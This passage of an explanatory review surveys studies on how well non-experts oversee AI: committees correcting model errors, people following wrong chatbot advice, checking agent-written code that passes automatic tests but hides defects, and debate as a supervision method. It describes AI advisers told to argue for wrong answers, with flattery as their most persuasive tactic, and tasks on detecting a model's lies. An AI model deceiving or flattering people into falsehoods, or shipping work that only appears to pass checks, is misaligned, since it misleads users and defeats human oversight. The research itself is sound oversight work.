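The committees were right on 127 of the items that Sonnet got wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right 78% of the time. But both were wrong on 220 items, compared with the roughly 130 expected if their errors had been unrelated.

The correlation between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between the errors of people and those of a model. On these tasks, a committee of ordinary people therefore complemented a model better than another model did.

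The results don't show that non-experts are generally about as accurate as AI systems, because the researchers wanted tasks on which both make mistakes. They looked for datasets where a model they used for screening scored below 70%. They rejected a test of spotting hidden backdoors in computer code, for example, because the model was right 95.8% of the time. On a test like that, people can correct at most 42 of every 1,000 answers, and could easily do more harm than good by overruling correct ones.

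### What happened when a model helped

Other participants judged the same items with help from a model. In one version, Sonnet suggested up to three answers with a short reason for each. The interface showed the answers in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence. In the other, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person. It then combined the answers or divided the task further.

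The table compares the committees' accuracy on items that the same model got right when working alone with their accuracy on items it got wrong. The figures in the first column can be calculated from those in the other columns.

| Committee | Items the model got right | Items the model got wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Sonnet's suggested answers | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
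| No help, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Gemini's smaller questions | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely changed when people saw Sonnet's suggestions, but they were much less useful as checkers. Committees without the suggestions could have corrected Sonnet on 127 of every 1,000 items, compared with about 71 for committees that had them.

When people judged whether a model had lied, Sonnet's preferred answer was sometimes wrong while another of its suggestions was right. Of those who chose one of its suggestions in these cases, only 11% picked the right one, which is worse than choosing at random. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. Its reasons for the wrong answer may have been more convincing, or people may have found that answer plausible on their own.

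The smaller questions were meant to draw on people's own knowledge, but people often had few left to answer. In the dataset about cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people spent most of their time reviewing its work.

Without help, committees recognized 89.7% of the dangerous robot plans in one set, compared with 81.2% when they were given suggested answers and 84.9% when they were given smaller questions. Committees with help also raised fewer false alarms about safe plans, so they may have become more lenient without getting better at telling safe plans from dangerous ones.

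### Did the help cause the decline?

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons of conditions, not causal effects. They collected the data for each condition in separate studies, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. Only 11 people made all the unaided judgments of robot plans (at least 1,920), while 21 and 43 people judged the plans with the two kinds of help. A few strict judges among the 11 could account for much of the difference.

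The helping models also couldn't search the web, while the models used for comparison could on two of the datasets. This might explain why Sonnet's suggestions lowered committees' accuracy on one set of factual questions by 26.3 percentage points. People without help may have looked up the answers, while those with help may have accepted answers Sonnet gave from memory.

A data problem also nearly distorted the results. In the dataset about cultures, the researchers' software discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because people hadn't typed them in the expected format. It discarded almost none of the answers from people using the smaller questions, whose interface limited what they could enter. Until the researchers fixed this problem, it accounted for most of the apparent benefit of the smaller questions on that dataset.

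The decline on items the model got wrong is still credible, because it appeared with both kinds of help and randomized experiments have found that people often accept wrong answers from AI.

### Following wrong advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning problems adapted from a test that includes the bat-and-ball problem. Some people worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and a wrong answer to others. The three experiments had 1,372 participants in total.

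Futurism's *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them* reports that the 359 participants in one experiment followed 92.7% of the right answers they received from a chatbot and 79.8% of the wrong ones. People chose to consult the chatbot on more than half of the problems. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when its answer was wrong.

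These people rejected about 20% of the wrong answers (the catch rate) and about 7% of the right ones (the false alarm rate). They could tell the two apart to some extent, but they missed most of the errors. The problems were short, and anyone could have checked them with a little arithmetic or logic.

Relying on the chatbot could still be sensible. If access still raised accuracy by 25 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong, it would raise average accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than 37.5% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, accuracy would rise by 21 points. The danger is greatest where a few errors matter much more than average accuracy.

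The pattern persisted when people had a time limit, and when they were paid for right answers and told how they had done. Consulting the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors. People who trusted AI more, or enjoyed effortful thinking less, were more likely to follow the chatbot.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender" and propose adding AI to dual-process theory as a third system of thinking, alongside intuition and deliberation, but their results don't require one. People have always relied on outside sources for answers, and the mock jurors in New Jersey who relied on an expert's credentials did something similar. To show that AI needs its own category, an experiment would at least have to compare advice from AI with advice from people.

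### Saying "I don't know"

A non-expert can also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to do so. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that people rarely describe online so that the AI's answers would almost always be wrong.

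Participants could ask for the AI's advice in the first four experiments in the table, while in the last one the advice appeared automatically. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for saying "I don't know".

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
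| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | – | 7% |
| 4, payment | 39% | 7% | – | 14% |

People with access to AI almost never said "I don't know". They gave fewer right answers than people without it, and they were more confident. In the second experiment, average confidence without payment was 75.9 among people with AI and 29.6 among those without it.

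Payment made people ask for advice a little less often and get more answers right when they had AI. But judging by the rates in the second experiment, paid participants with AI still lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with 1 to 3 cents for those without it, when they could have lost nothing by always answering "I don't know."

It would be reasonable to stop answering "I don't know" if the AI's advice were good. The experiments used a model called Step 3.5 Flash. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5, those models often answered all but the hardest one correctly. Participants also had little chance of spotting Step 3.5 Flash's errors, since someone who has never seen *Momo* can't tell from an answer whether the turtle is green. The experiments therefore show how readily people trust AI on a subject where it does badly, but are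 weaker evidence of how well people can check its reasoning.

### Do people learn how far to trust an assistant?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing whether users learn with experience which systems to ignore. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The questions were misleading enough that students in a pilot study got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing between the two options.

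The adviser was usually an AI assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth conversation.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, assistants that had been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and assistants that had been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Jones and colleagues treat the two kinds of assistant as equally persuasive without feedback, so the 10-point difference probably isn't meaningful.

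People can therefore learn quickly when to distrust an assistant, but only if they find out when it was wrong. A programmer may find out when the code fails, but a patient asking about screening may not, and he might trust the assistant just as much after several fluent conversations as he did before.

The fourth experiment compared AI assistants with human advisers. Participants followed the AI 83% of the time and other people 65% of the time, and a good track record helped the AI more than it helped people. This is better evidence than Shaw and Nave's that people treat AI differently from human advisers. But the difference could also be because the AI explained its answers better, since the human advisers were other participants, who sometimes argued for the right answer with mistaken reasoning.

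### Can AI persuade people of falsehoods?

When Trouche and colleagues gave students written arguments about reasoning problems, arguments for the right answer persuaded them, while arguments for wrong answers almost never did. Jones and colleagues found little sign that true answers had this advantage. In their study, advisers arguing for a true answer were more successful only when participants had been very confident in their original answer.

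The difference may arise because students in Trouche's experiments read arguments that other participants had written, while most of Jones's participants talked to a model that could answer objections and argue fluently for either side. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion, although advisers may also have flattered people who were already starting to agree.

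In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This suggests that people can't count on an AI's arguments being clumsy when its conclusion is false.

An AI can be more persuasive than a person without changing what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they would give. Each group had only about 140 people, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than a third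 of a standard deviation.

### Who catches the errors?

People vary a lot in how well they check AI output. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 Americans to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The task needs care but little expertise, because the right figure is in the table.

People's attitudes to AI, measured at least a week before the task, predicted their performance better than age, sex or other demographic facts. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Making people more sceptical might not make them more accurate, because the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random and sceptics may also be more careful in general.

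The researchers randomly assigned some people to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These people put in less effort and accepted more wrong figures, presumably because accepting a figure was quicker. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. Checkers may therefore report more errors if doing so doesn't create extra work for them, for example if someone else makes the corrections.

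Beck and colleagues point out that people who see the same AI suggestion may agree with each other because it influenced all of them. If all the members of a committee have seen the AI's answer, the committee loses some of the independence that makes it useful.

Checking longer work is harder still. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used an AI agent to write short computer programs. All knew at least basic Python, the language they used, so they had more relevant training than most non-experts. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements or failed in an unusual case. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

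Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. They may have noticed slightly more, because a few people could have seen a problem and failed to fix it. In 79% of the cases where they left a defect in place, they rated their confidence in the program four or five out of five. They readily noticed defects that made the checks fail.

| Skill in Python | Participants | Hidden defects fixed |
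|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

Programming skill helped people check the output, but experience with AI agents didn't detectably help. People who often delegate work to AI may get better at delegating without getting better at checking.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairs, so the difference doesn't show that telling people to spend longer would help. Participants also typed for a smaller share of the time when they succeeded. They may have been reading or thinking, which keystroke counts don't measure.

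Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks. The researchers then showed them how their programs had performed, and participants fixed 51% in the next three. The feedback may have taught people to look beyond the automatic checks, as feedback taught Jones's participants to distrust a bad assistant. Practice with the tasks could also explain the improvement.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a faultless task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from just six people, so this evidence is tentative.

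### Showing evidence without a verdict

Shi and colleagues describe earlier work by Jain and colleagues, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2026), in which people checked factual claims with help from a model. People relied on that help more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the model's verdict, but seeing the verdict led them to trust the model too much.

Showing people evidence without a verdict leaves them to judge the claim themselves, rather than giving them an answer to agree with. This should work best when they can understand the evidence once somebody finds it. For example, a person checking when a politician took office needs only the right page. But the man with the prostate leaflet might read three more articles about survival rates without seeing anything wrong with them.

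A model that selects the evidence can also mislead people by leaving something out, as the leaflet on hormone replacement therapy did. Hiding the model's verdict doesn't prevent this.

### Judging before seeing the advice

People can also record their own judgment before they see the AI's, which at least makes any later change of mind visible. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this approach, citing a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that made people think for themselves reduced their reliance on AI.

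*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 South Korean employees chose a pension portfolio and then received an aggressive or a cautious recommendation from AI. Those who revised their choice typically made about half of the recommended change, and also made some changes unrelated to the advice.

Someone who always moves halfway towards the advice gets half the benefit when it is good and half the harm when it is bad, so this is not a substitute for checking it. The two recommendations came from leading AI models given identical information, and participants moved towards whichever one they saw. The advice changed how much risk they took even when it didn't improve their return for that risk.

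All the participants made a choice before they saw the advice. Without a comparison group that saw the advice from the start, the experiment can't show whether choosing first made them more independent. Some participants wrongly believed that their own portfolio was clearly better. They revised it as much as the others did, but less in the direction of the advice. A first judgment can therefore keep people from following good advice as well as bad.

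### Subtasks and critiques

Dividing a task into smaller questions has a similar weakness to scoring the parts of a document separately. Shi and colleagues report that in experiments by Xu and colleagues (2026), dividing tasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely when people had to detect deception. The smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation, and none were about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

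A model can write a critique that points out possible errors, so that people only have to confirm them. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. People who used it reviewed code better than people working alone. They caught about as many bugs as the model did by itself, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

People and models make different mistakes, so another approach is to keep their judgments separate and choose between them afterwards. Shi and colleagues tried this with 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even when they picked the best rule for choosing in each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

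The main difficulty is knowing whom to believe about a given item. For a randomly chosen pair of Sonnet's answers, one right and one wrong, its stated confidence is higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement within a human committee is a weaker guide, at 64%. People who had worked through Gemini's smaller questions were less likely to correct its mistakes, but they felt more confident, so the confidence-based rule chose their answers more often.

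### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. They hoped that a false claim would be easier to expose than to defend, so that judges who couldn't find a flaw on their own could recognize it when the other model pointed it out.

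Early studies of whether debate helps non-experts judge answers had mixed results. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022) found no benefit from giving people one round of opposing arguments. Khan et al. (2024) tested longer debates between models about a story that the judges couldn't read. Non-expert judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had only the question. According to a review by Shi et al., debate helps mainly when the debaters have information the judge lacks.

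In Khan's experiment, the models could quote from the story, which gave the judges evidence they could rely on. Debates about whether a treatment works may have no equivalent, and judges would then have to compare arguments whose premises they can't check, as Goldman's novice does when listening to two experts.

Jones's finding that AI can argue about as well for falsehoods as for truths is a reason for concern, but the study had no opponent arguing back, so it didn't test debate. To rebut the prostate leaflet, an opponent would only have to explain lead-time bias. The greater risk is that neither model identifies the flaw. Sonnet and Gemini shared more mistakes with each other than either did with people, so a debate between two models might leave out an objection that a person would raise.
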